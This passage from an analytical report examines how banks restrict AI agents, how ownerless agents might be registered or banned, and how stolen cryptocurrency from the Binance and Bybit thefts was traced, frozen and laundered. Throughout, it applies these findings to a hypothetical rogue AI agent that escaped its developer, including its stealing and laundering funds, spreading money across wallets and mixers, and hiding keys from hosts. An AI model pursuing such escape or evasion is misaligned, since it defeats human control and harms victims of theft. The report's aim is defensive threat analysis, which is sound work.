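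The banks had already started to restrict such agents. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. The next day, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that an AI had authorised, and that it wanted a human to approve withdrawals. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) relays these remarks and reports that Citigroup has a stricter policy, under which third-party agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions. Citigroup's customers can still grant read-only access to approved providers. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley had also begun to block third-party agents. JPMorgan and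 Wells Fargo were rewriting their customer terms to restrict automated access.

The bankers often used "rogue agents" to mean assistants that exceed their instructions but still have an owner. There is much less evidence of agents escaping human control. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that the reports contain no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Agent log-ins are better documented, because Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, discussed them publicly. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week.

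Accounts differ on how well banks can recognise these agents. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites a person in the industry who said that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using shared passwords. Mills' sources said that many banks cannot tell whether an agent is doing what the user wants, and one bank executive found it hard to tell an authorised agent from one that had got into an account on its own. Both accounts could be accurate if banks catch the well-known assistants, which do little to hide, and miss others. Wurster thinks that Schwab's numbers are low because few people use agents for their finances. They would also be low if Schwab failed to recognise most agents, and a count of blocked attempts cannot show which explanation is right.

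The law is also complicated when customers willingly share their passwords. The person quoted by Dunya News said that a bank cannot call a transaction unauthorised when the customer supplied the login. Banks usually have to refund American consumers for unauthorised electronic transfers, so whether a transfer counts as unauthorised could decide who bears the loss. IBTimes UK points out that a customer who lets an assistant review her finances has not necessarily approved every transfer it makes.

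The banks also have a commercial interest in these restrictions. Albu reports that they have told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Blocking all transactions by agents would protect a bank's low-interest deposits as well as its customers, so the restrictions don't prove that the security risk is as large as the executives say.

Approved connections may be the part of the banks' response that helps most in finding rogue agents. Schwab is building one that would let outside AI tools read balances and do research but not move money. Suppose that a bank sees 10,000 automated log-ins a day, and 10 of them, or one in 1,000, come from intruders, whether human criminals' software or rogue agents. If 95% of customers' assistants switched to the approved connection, about 510 automated log-ins a day would remain, and one in 50 would be an intruder.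 The ban on shared passwords therefore makes each remaining log-in more suspicious, provided that customers find the approved connection good enough to use. Read-only access might not satisfy people who want an assistant to pay their bills.

Neither the ban nor the approved connection directly catches a rogue agent that opened its own account under a false identity, because the bank has no real customer's habits to compare with the agent's. But the new terms could make such an account easier to close. A bank that prohibits automated log-ins can act on signs of automation without first showing that the money is criminal.

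### Asking every customer

A seller that can't tell agents from humans could require every customer to present a credential, either as a human or as a registered agent, and would then not need to detect agents. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, accepts that a reliable system of agent identifiers would also require identifiers for humans. *How to Count AIs* says its proposal would spare humans this requirement, but the duty it places on sellers would be hard to enforce online without human identifiers.

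The main drawback would be a loss of anonymity. Ball wants to keep anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts, and suggests that a website could confirm that an account belongs to a human without learning which human. He would not extend anonymity to large-scale cloud computing. Limiting the requirement to large cloud purchases would exempt nearly all ordinary customers while covering the resource that a growing rogue agent needs most. An agent could still rent one server at a time to stay below the threshold, or use a borrowed or stolen human credential.

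The law would also have to define which programs count as agents. Gong includes any program that can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority, which could cover even a simple script that controls a wallet. A law using that definition would cover a great many harmless payment programs. If the law covered only advanced AI, sellers would have to judge how capable a customer's software was, which is harder than recognizing that the customer is software.

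### Banning or registering self-sovereign agents

A self-sovereign agent, which has no owner, is difficult to fit into any register. *How to Count AIs* would require each A-corp to have an identifiable human owner. If its proposed mandate became law, a self-sovereign agent could not register, and businesses would have to refuse to deal with it. This would effectively ban self-sovereign agents from lawful markets, even those that had done no harm.

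A ban would be simple for sellers to follow, because they would only have to ask whether a human is responsible for the agent. It would also reduce the income of agents that support themselves through lawful work, and the freelance results suggest that many of them would be close to break-even. Ball reports meeting well-funded people who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. A ban would remove much of the profit in doing so, but not the motive of people who see it as performance art.

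Ball thinks a ban would be mostly a mistake. He believes self-sovereign agents are inevitable and some may do useful, lawful work. If the law shut them out of legitimate markets, they could pay for computing power only through crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, in which prohibition made the drug trade more harmful. He would give every agent a persistent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Agents acting for a person would have to be traceable to that person, and ownerless agents would have identifiers of their own. Authorities would blacklist agents that committed crimes and freeze their assets. The rest could trade but would still face limits in the physical world, such as on buying houses or operating construction equipment.

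The comparison with drugs supports Ball only if an excluded agent can make a living from crime. Drug dealers still had willing customers under a ban, but an agent that could write blog posts and not steal would run out of money. The argument becomes stronger as agents get better at fraud and hacking. But an agent skilled enough to live by crime may earn more from it than from lawful work, and then access to lawful markets would not deter it from crime unless it also had something to lose.

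How much a registered agent would lose by being blacklisted depends on the price of a new identity. Suppose the agent earns a surplus of $1,000 a month from lawful work and expects to continue for another year. If it were certain to be caught, blacklisting would cost it $12,000, which should deter a calculating agent from smaller thefts. But if it could get a new identifier for $1,000, blacklisting would cost it only $1,000 plus any money the authorities froze. Registering again would therefore need to be expensive, perhaps because each registration requires a large deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the law.

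Ball also considers attaching the identifier to the AI model, so that crimes by some copies could lead to the exclusion of every self-sovereign agent that runs on it. An excluded agent could not get around this by registering again unless it could disguise its model. The rule would also penalise copies that had obeyed the law, and Ball says that one offence should not be enough for exclusion.

Neither policy offers much to an agent that has escaped from its developer. Registering would reveal its location to a company that wants to shut it down, so it would have reason to stay hidden even if the register accepted agents without owners. The choice between a ban and a register matters more for agents that somebody released deliberately or abandoned, because nobody is trying to recover them.

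Ball says nobody is close to building the identity system he describes. He expects a US government effort to build it to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a company or nonprofit that does not exist yet might do better. Until such a system exists, a seller has no way to tell a lawful ownerless agent from a criminal one. Cautious sellers would refuse both, and the effect would be close to the ban Ball opposes.

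## Measuring how much stolen cryptocurrency can be traced and frozen

An agent that no bank or register accepts could still keep its savings in cryptocurrency. Anyone can see the payments it makes on a public blockchain, but few people can stop them. Thefts give the best evidence of how much investigators can trace and freeze, because the victims know what they lost and the blockchain records where it went. In the largest theft on record, on 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange.

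### How investigators follow the coins

A trace usually starts with an address that a victim has reported. The ledger publicly lists the sender, recipient, amount and time of every payment, so anyone can follow the coins from address to address. But one person can have thousands of addresses, and the ledger doesn't name their owners.

To trace stolen cryptocurrency, investigators group addresses that probably belong to the same owner. A bitcoin payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and the sender needs the private key to each one. If addresses A and B pay together in January, and B and C pay together in March, all three probably have one owner. In a 2013 study, Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn some of their addresses. Grouping then let them put names to about 1.8 million addresses. On the Ethereum blockchain,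 each payment comes from a single address, so analysts rely on weaker signs, such as which wallet supplied the money for another wallet's first transaction fees.

The investigator also needs a rule for stolen coins that mix with legitimate ones. Suppose an address holds $90 of legitimate money, receives $10 of stolen money and then pays out $10. If she assumes that the oldest money leaves first, none of the payment counts as stolen. If she spreads the theft evenly over the balance, $1 does. If she treats everything that leaves the address as suspect, all $10 does. Two competent firms can therefore report different totals from the same ledger.

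Thieves often swap coins on one blockchain for coins on another. The two ledgers are separate, so an investigator has to match a payment into the swap service on one blockchain with a payment out of it on the other. Some services publish both payments. For others, she looks for payments of nearly the same value within a few minutes of each other. If the swap happens inside an ordinary exchange, only the exchange has a record of it.

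Companies such as TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis sell databases that label addresses as belonging to a particular exchange, mixer or known thief. They collect labels by sending small payments to services, reading court records and taking reports from victims. If stolen coins reach a deposit address labeled as an exchange's, police can ask that exchange for the customer's name. The usefulness of the trace then depends on how well the exchange verified the customer's identity.

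Mistakes accumulate along the way. If each link in a chain is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a chain of ten links is right only about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Outsiders can rarely measure the error rate of tracing software because the companies that make it keep their databases secret. In the US case over the cryptocurrency mixer Bitcoin Fog, a Chainalysis witness knew of no scientific study of the accuracy of the company's software. The judge still admitted the evidence in 2024.

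Mixers interfere with the grouping step. In a CoinJoin, several people combine their bitcoin in one payment, and each receives the same amount at a new address. The sending addresses have different owners, so the usual rule of assigning them to one owner gives the wrong answer. If 100 people each put in one coin, an investigator using only the ledger has a 1% chance of picking the right output for any one of them. But if a thief supplied 80 of the 100 coins, each output has an 80% chance of being his. A pool can therefore hide a small sum, but a very large theft is hard to hide this way.

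### Who can freeze what

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the coins at an address by adding the address to a list in the coin's smart contract. Any transfer from that address then fails, even if the thief has the private key. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also cancel frozen coins and issue replacements to the rightful owner. According to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026), Tether claims to have frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion, or 17%. Some of the frozen money belonged to sanctioned governments and firms, so the low rate of return does not by itself show that victims fail to get their money back.

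Exchanges can freeze coins that customers have deposited with them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether in a private wallet, as IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* explains. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, is a partial exception because its Security Council has emergency powers, which it used after the Binance theft to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens.

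Otherwise, police can take bitcoin only by obtaining the key. In February 2022 the US Justice Department seized bitcoin then worth $3.6 billion, stolen in a 2016 hack of the exchange Bitfinex, after agents decrypted a file of private keys in a suspect's cloud storage account. For more than five years, the ledger had shown where most of the coins were, but investigators could not recover them without the keys.

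Swap service operators could also refuse to process stolen coins. The FBI has urged operators of THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains, to block transactions linked to North Korean hackers. After the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, some THORChain operators voted to halt trading in ether, but others reversed the vote within minutes. A network that nobody owns can therefore block payments in principle, but only if enough operators agree.

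### The first hour after the Binance theft

The Binance attackers spent months preparing. According to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), Binance's own report describes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tooling, which together gave them access to the systems that sign withdrawals. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* estimates that $6.36 billion then left Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes.

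Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) cites Ari Redbord of TRM Labs as saying that Tether and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour. That is 84% of the $2.85 billion that Elliptic counted as frozen three weeks later. By the next day, TRM counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen by stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum's Security Council, so most of the amount frozen depended on how quickly a few organisations acted on the first alerts.

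Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM's finding that the thieves sold USDT and borrowed ether against it before the freezes took effect. They ended up with more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, then worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze.

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and TRM reached the same conclusion with "high confidence" on 30 October. TRM cited similarities with earlier thefts, including small withdrawals from the mixer Tornado Cash to fund a wallet in advance, and signatures the attackers had collected beforehand and used in one burst. It also relied on unpublished intelligence, so outsiders can check only part of its case. North Korea denies involvement, and Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack* quotes Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister,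 calling the accusation "a grave political provocation".

By 6 November, the thieves had used more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions across 16 blockchains, an average of one transaction every 11 seconds. Elliptic concluded that the laundering was "clearly automated" but had seen no sign that an AI agent was making decisions. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports that by 23 November, Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions, and had traced at least $247 million into CoinJoins. A single coordinator, known only by a pseudonym, had arranged nearly all of the CoinJoins that Elliptic identified. The mixed coins made up about 4% of the total stolen.

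### Frozen, located or unmoved

Some reports said that about $3 billion had been frozen, and others that about $3 billion was still in the thieves' wallets. Both were roughly right, because they referred to different halves of the stolen money. On 30 October Binance said that $3 billion had been frozen. It later lowered this to about $2.85 billion that other companies had "frozen or intercepted", according to CNA's *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets*. On 6 November Elliptic also counted $2.85 billion as frozen, and it separately found about $3.11 billion that had not been frozen, in addresses linked to the theft.

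The US government has published its own totals. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* gives the 12 November figure, and the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a later one.

| Date | Who counted | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | TRM, in TRM Labs | nearly $2.7 billion | Frozen by stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum |
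| 6 November | Elliptic, in The Block | $2.85 billion | Frozen |
| 6 November | Elliptic, in The Block | $3.11 billion | In linked addresses, not frozen |
| 12 November | US government, in CBS News | more than $2.7 billion | Frozen by government and companies together |
| 20 November | Elliptic, in UA.News | $2.35 billion | In linked wallets, not frozen |
| 23 November | Justice Department | more than $2.9 billion | Frozen, seized or returned with US help |

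The freezes stopped roughly 42% to 46% of the stolen funds, depending on whose figures one uses. TRM's figures give 42% ($2.7 billion of $6.36 billion), and Elliptic's give 44% ($2.85 billion of $6.43 billion). The Justice Department says only that "more than $6 billion" was stolen; its $2.9 billion would be 46% of $6.3 billion. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes an official's claim to have halted "about half" of the theft, which is a little high.

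The totals differ partly because coin prices keep changing. TRM valued the stolen coins at $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion when it published, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Price changes also affect the amount unaccounted for. Subtracting the frozen coins and those in linked wallets from Elliptic's total leaves $470 million missing on 6 November and $1.23 billion on 20 November. Some of this had passed through mixers or been cashed out, but a 10% fall in prices would cut the value of the linked wallets by about $300 million even if no coins moved.

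Binance has not yet recovered most of the frozen money, or at least has not disclosed that it has. On 12 November the Justice Department announced court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, and on 23 November it announced an action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion. A judge must then decide who has a legitimate claim. A court in Abu Dhabi has ordered Circle and 17 other companies, none of which it accuses of wrongdoing, to keep stolen coins frozen, and another hearing is due on 1 December. Tether is dealing with Binance directly. Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order* notes that the $6.5 billion is the scope of a related order against the unidentified thieves, not a sum anyone has recovered. That order forbids the thieves to move their coins, but it has no practical effect on wallets whose keys they hold.

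### Bybit at the same ages

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a theft the FBI also attributed to TraderTraitor. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published progress reports 11 and 27 days later, so the two thefts can be compared in their second and fourth weeks.

| | Binance | Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $6.43 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Frozen, second week | 44% | 3% |
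| Frozen, fourth week | 44% | 3.5% |
| Located but not frozen, second week | 48% | 77% |
| Located but not frozen, fourth week | 37% | 89% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable. Elliptic's figures for Binance cover coins in linked addresses, while Zhou counted everything his investigators could still follow, including coins the thieves had already swapped. His figure rose between the two reports because investigators traced some coins they had earlier lost. It then fell to 69% by 21 April, when he said 28% had "gone dark".

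The difference in the share frozen is too large for definitions to explain. At Bybit, the thieves took ether and tokens that stand for ether, so issuers had hardly any stablecoins to freeze. At Binance, stablecoin issuers froze $2.67 billion. Of the $3.76 billion that issuers did not freeze, companies and the Arbitrum council had frozen or intercepted at most about $180 million, or 5%, which is close to the Bybit result. The Binance case therefore shows that issuers can act quickly, but it is not evidence that anyone has become better at stopping bitcoin or ether. A thief who took the same sum entirely in ether might have kept 95% of it.

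The Binance thieves have been slower to launder what they kept. Zhou reported that Bybit's attackers had converted 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin within 11 days. In the Binance case, Elliptic had traced about $175 million of conversions into bitcoin by 7 November, nine days after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). That was about 8% of the unfrozen coins that were not originally bitcoin. The thieves may have more than their usual methods can handle. On 6 November, Elliptic thought they had turned only a "negligible amount" into cash.

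### North Korea's yearly totals

TRM estimates that North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The Binance theft accounts for half of the total, and the five largest thefts together account for $9.1 billion, or 71%. The other 95 incidents averaged about $39 million. Without the Binance theft, 2026 would have been an ordinary year, with about $1 billion stolen.

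| Year | Chainalysis | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | $850 million (TRM) |
| 2023 | $660 million | at least $600 million (TRM) |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | $800 million (TRM); $1.19 billion (Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team) |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | more than $2 billion by early October (Elliptic) |
| 2026, to 30 October | | $7.4 billion (TRM) |

The 2022 figures differ by a factor of two, mainly because each firm decides for itself which thefts to attribute to North Korea and how sure it must be. Chainalysis first published $1 billion for 2023 and cut it to $660 million a year later, after concluding that North Korea was probably not behind some of the large thefts. Chainalysis counted $6.75 billion in total to the end of 2025, while TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion. Thefts spread across many individuals are also easy to miss. American officials blame North Korea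 for a scheme called FaceStealer, which took $400 million over 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings.

These firms sell tracing services to governments and exchanges, so they benefit commercially from alarming totals. That is a reason to be careful with their figures but not to dismiss them, since Chainalysis has revised at least one total downwards. A bigger problem is that governments buy data from the same firms, so an official figure that agrees with a commercial one may not be independent of it.

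### The law on exchanges, issuers and private wallets

The Financial Action Task Force extended its standards to cryptocurrency in 2019. Under the standards, countries should license or register exchanges and similar firms, and require them to check customers, report suspicious transactions and follow the travel rule. The standards are not law until a country adopts them. In June 2025 the task force reported that 99 jurisdictions had passed or were passing travel-rule laws for cryptocurrency. Because the standards place duties on firms, they don't cover payments between two self-custodied wallets with no firm involved.

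The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, regulates stablecoins in the United States and takes effect by 18 January 2027. The proposed rules on identifying customers and freezing coins described earlier would implement it. Issuers will also have to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of coins, and American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's coins unless that issuer can obey lawful orders to freeze or seize them. An order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision but need not name their owner. The Act's restrictions on who may issue and offer stablecoins do not apply to direct transfers between two individuals or to the use of self-custodied wallets.

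The European Union already requires exchanges to send identifying details with every cryptocurrency transfer, however small. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from their own self-custodied wallet, the exchange must verify that the customer controls it. From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will forbid exchanges to keep anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide the payer, and will require them to identify customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000. The ban will not cover firms that only supply software or hardware for self-custodied wallets and have no control over the coins. People in the EU will still be able to hold and send coins privately, but will find it harder to exchange them without giving a name.

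Mixers have been harder to regulate. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, but a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The people who build and run mixers are more exposed to prosecution. In 2025, a jury convicted a Tornado Cash developer of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and a court sent the two founders of Samourai Wallet, which arranged CoinJoins, to prison.

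A sanctions case against an AI agent might run into the same difficulty as the Tornado Cash case. A court would probably accept that an agent's coins are property, since they can change hands. But American sanctions law generally requires a foreign country or foreign national to have an interest in the property, and an escaped agent may have no owner of any nationality. A court order tied to a specific crime, such as the theft of the coins, would be a safer option for the authorities.

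### What carries over to an AI agent

The Binance case suggests that if a rogue agent stole stablecoins on a large scale, issuers could freeze a good part of the money within an hour, provided the victim noticed immediately. But the $3.58 billion the Binance thieves kept would rent 10,000 H100-equivalents for about 16 years at the $219 million a year estimated earlier. The $247 million that went through CoinJoins would cover more than a year.

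A state that steals cryptocurrency needs to convert it into ordinary money, and the record so far suggests that this is the slow step. An AI agent might skip it by paying a hosting company that accepts bitcoin or ether directly. But the company could check the paying address against a list of addresses linked to stolen funds before switching on the machines, as exchanges already do with deposits. The check costs little per payment, though it would catch only coins that investigators had already labelled as stolen.

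A theft by a rogue AI agent would be harder to attribute. TRM linked the Binance theft to TraderTraitor because it resembled earlier thefts by the same group, but an agent that had just escaped would have no such history. Its laundering might also look much like the automated laundering that humans already run, so investigators might not realise for some time that no human was involved. Issuers could still freeze any stablecoins in the meantime.

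Tracing is much less useful against an agent that earns its money. Nobody reports a freelance payment as theft, so investigators have no wallet address to start from. The agent could receive 23 payments a month from clients, pay a $14,600 server bill, and look like any small business on the ledger. If investigators searched the whole blockchain for suspicious patterns, they would have the same problem as banks, because legitimate wallets far outnumber illicit ones, but they would have no customer files to help separate them.

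Small thefts also attract less attention than large ones. Tether says it has helped American agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about 1.6 billion USDT, an average of about $446,000 per wallet. A few very large freezes raise that average, and Tether does not publish how many of the wallets held small sums. But an agent that kept a month's rent in each of several wallets would hold only about 3% of the average in each, and police with limited time may not pursue such small sums.

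Investigators would be in a much stronger position once they knew one of the agent's wallets. If a hosting company found a rogue copy on one of its servers and reported the address that had paid the rent, the police could follow the ledger back to the clients or victims who had paid the agent, and forward to any other host it was paying. If the copies shared a wallet, the police could find all of them from that address. If each copy had its own wallet, someone would still have had to fund it, and a direct payment from the parent copy would permanently link the two wallets. The agent could try to hide the link by passing the money through a mixer first, but this would add fees and delay.

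Investigators might also be able to recover the private key, as they did in the Bitfinex case. An agent has to keep its key somewhere it can use it, so a host that saved the server's memory and disk before switching it off might find the key, which would let police move even bitcoin and ether. This would fail if the agent kept its key inside a sealed part of the chip, as the Spore.fun agents do, or if another copy of the agent emptied the wallet first. A host that deleted the rogue copy without saving this data would lose the chance to recover the key.

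## Estimating what laundering and sanctions evasion cost

North Korea loses some of the value of the cryptocurrency it steals before spending it. Intermediaries take fees, issuers and police freeze or seize some of the money, and the rest may arrive late. A rogue agent that stole cryptocurrency would probably lose money in the same ways, so controls can reduce its proceeds even from coins that nobody freezes.

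If a thief takes S, the authorities and companies stop a share s, and each intermediary i keeps a share f_i of what passes through its hands, the usable sum is:

$$U = S\,(1-s)(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

About 3.5% of the money stolen from Bybit had been frozen four weeks after the theft. If three intermediaries then took illustrative fees of 1%, 1% and 10% in turn, the thieves would keep about 85% of the stolen money.

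### What launderers charge

Moving cryptocurrency around is cheap. US prosecutors said that the mixer Bitcoin Fog charged 2% to 2.5%. Samourai Wallet's founders collected about $4.5 million on more than $2 billion of transactions, or roughly 0.2%. *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (Griffin and Mei, 2024) estimates that "pig butchering" scammers, who befriend victims and talk them into fake investments, paid about 0.87% in transaction fees to reroute their proceeds.

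Turning the proceeds into ordinary money can cost much more, depending on how risky they are to handle. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, describes a Treasury example from 2022 in which a Chinese broker took dollars from a Mexican cartel, paid it in pesos and kept 2%. The Treasury singled out these brokers because they were cheaper than traditional ones. Third parties sometimes buy North Korea's stolen coins at a discount, according to *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI based on 25 interviews. Chainalysis puts the usual discount on openly tainted stablecoins at 10% to 20%.

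Stolen stablecoins sell at a discount partly because issuers might freeze them. Someone who buys a dollar of them for 90 cents breaks even if issuers freeze 10% of such coins before resale. The risk of a freeze therefore lowers the price thieves get even for coins that are never frozen, and faster freezing should make the discount larger.

Estimates of how much launderers lose in total are poor. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes the losses to price swings, operating costs, fees and law enforcement, but gives no percentage. CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* quotes a guess that freezes, fees and brokers took 15%, leaving "over $1.5 billion". The Bybit theft alone could not have left that much, because $1.5 billion less 15% is $1.28 billion.

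If a freelancing agent could reach ordinary money only through a broker, even a modest fee would increase the work it has to do. Without a fee, it needs about 23 accepted projects a month to rent an eight-GPU server. A 2% fee would raise that to 24, and a 15% fee to about 27.

### What delay costs

By September 2025, seven months after the Bybit theft, the thieves had probably cashed out everything they had kept, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. That is an average of about $7 million a day. A single Hong Kong broker had already helped them cash out more than $100 million by April.

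Launderers do some of this work to guard against freezes. Owen and També cite a July 2025 article by ZeroShadow, a company that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, which reports that the launderers split the Bybit money into sums as small as $30,000 so that any single freeze would catch little of it. If every sale had been that small, they would have needed about 50,000 sales, or some 240 a day. North Korea's remote IT workers, who earn far less, were probably converting no more than about $6,000 a day in 2025. At that pace, converting $1 million would take five and a half months.

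Other stolen money has gone unlaundered for years. 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026), an article on a website about North Korea, cites a 2022 finding that the country held $170 million in unlaundered cryptocurrency from thefts dating back to 2017. The delay may not have cost the thieves much, because bitcoin's price rose several times over in those years. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether they were unable to launder the money or chose to wait.

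Delay seems to have defeated one theft almost completely. In March 2024, a developer who investigators believe is North Korean stole about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from the blockchain game Munchables. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the coins were on a small network called Blast, and outside services would move at most 3 ether off it at a time, so moving everything would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own service had no such limit but made every customer wait 14 days. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the money a day after the theft, following talks with Blast's creator. The team also attributes the failure to the thieves' inexperience with laundering, so better-prepared thieves might have kept more.

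An agent has to pay rent while it waits. Seven months of rent for one eight-GPU server is about $102,000, which a single theft might cover. For 10,000 H100-equivalents it is about $126 million, so an agent that large would need either large savings in a form its host accepts or a steady stream of already laundered money.

### North Korea's brokers and banks

North Korea sells most of its stolen cryptocurrency through over-the-counter (OTC) traders, who deal privately with customers instead of on an exchange's public market. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's October 2025 report, the usual final step is to convert the coins to Tether's USDT and send them to a trader, usually in China, who keeps a cut and pays out yuan. The yuan often goes into bank accounts that North Koreans control but that are in Chinese citizens' names. Because the coins are in USDT just before they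 become cash, Tether can freeze them at that point.

The team named networks of North Koreans and foreign helpers in six countries. The table gives examples, with Hong Kong standing for China.

| Place | What the team reported |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong | A broker helped to cash out more than $100 million from Bybit by April 2025 |
| Russia | A broker cashed out at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit |
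| Cambodia | The payment company Huione Pay handled at least $37.6 million from several thefts |
| Argentina | A collaborator handled more than $20 million over three years, some of it from other clients |
| United Arab Emirates | An associate of a North Korean banker laundered several million dollars in 2022 and 2023 |
| Vietnam | A helper converted more than $2 million of ordinary money into cryptocurrency from 2023 to 2025 |

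These sums total roughly $220 million, some of it IT workers' pay or money from older thefts. North Korea stole about $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025, so even eleven governments working together could publicly connect less than a tenth of that amount to particular helpers.

The team identified six OTC traders, Ye Dinrong, Tan Yongzhi, Wang Yicong, Zhang Yujun, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man, who was based in Hong Kong. Member states had been giving China information about several of them since 2023, including bank account details and photographs, but China did not indicate that it had acted. The United States sanctioned Wu and Cheng in April 2023. According to 38 North, they were reportedly still converting stolen coins that October.

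The report's summary says that North Korea used at least 15 Chinese banks. A later list has 18, from the largest state-owned banks to Dandong Rural Commercial Bank, near the North Korean border. Another list, of the banks behind one North Korean banker's payment cards, adds China CITIC Bank. The team does not accuse the banks of knowing whom they served. Most of the accounts it describes were in the names of Chinese citizens, so the banks faced the same problem as they do with money mules.

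Governments have acted against some of the helpers outside China. The team notified 35 countries before it published a second report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026). According to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026), the team credits Argentina, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam with meaningful steps by July 2026. Argentina opened an investigation into the collaborator in the table and froze some assets, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged document forger. Argentine police had earlier seized $15 million in cash from a Russian man whose network had converted stolen coins for North Korea and other clients.

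### What happened when governments closed a service

Russia and Iran use cryptocurrency mainly to make payments that banks would refuse. The available counts measure different things, so they should not be added together.

| Who counted | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | All transactions on Garantex, a Russian exchange, April 2019 to March 2025 | at least $96 billion |
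| Chainalysis | Transfers of A7A5, a rouble stablecoin, in its first year | $93.3 billion |
| US indictment, 2025 | Payments that one company allegedly made for sanctioned Russian banks | $530 million |
| Chainalysis | Activity at Iranian cryptocurrency services, 2025 | $7.8 billion |
| US Justice Department | Trades on Binance between American and Iranian users, 2018 to 2022 | $898 million |
| Elliptic | USDT that Iran's central bank bought | at least $507 million |

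The larger figures include a lot of ordinary trading and count the same money each time it moves. Only about $500 million of A7A5 was in circulation, so the average token would have changed hands nearly 190 times to produce $93.3 billion of transfers. The indictment, also summarised by the research website Crimson Vector, comes closer to measuring evasion because it concerns payments for named banks.

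Garantex is the best test of what closing a service achieves. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. Elliptic estimates that it processed more than $60 billion after that date, compared with about $36 billion in the three years before. Its average monthly volume rose from about $1 billion to $1.7 billion. Sanctions kept law-abiding Western firms away, but most of Garantex's customers were not Western firms.

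Seizure had a larger effect. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities took Garantex's websites and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million of its USDT. Garantex stopped trading within days. But the Treasury later said that Garantex's staff had set up a replacement, Grinex, and used A7A5 to give customers access to their balances again. Grinex had already handled billions of dollars by August 2025, when the Treasury sanctioned it, so Garantex's customers needed a few months at most to move.

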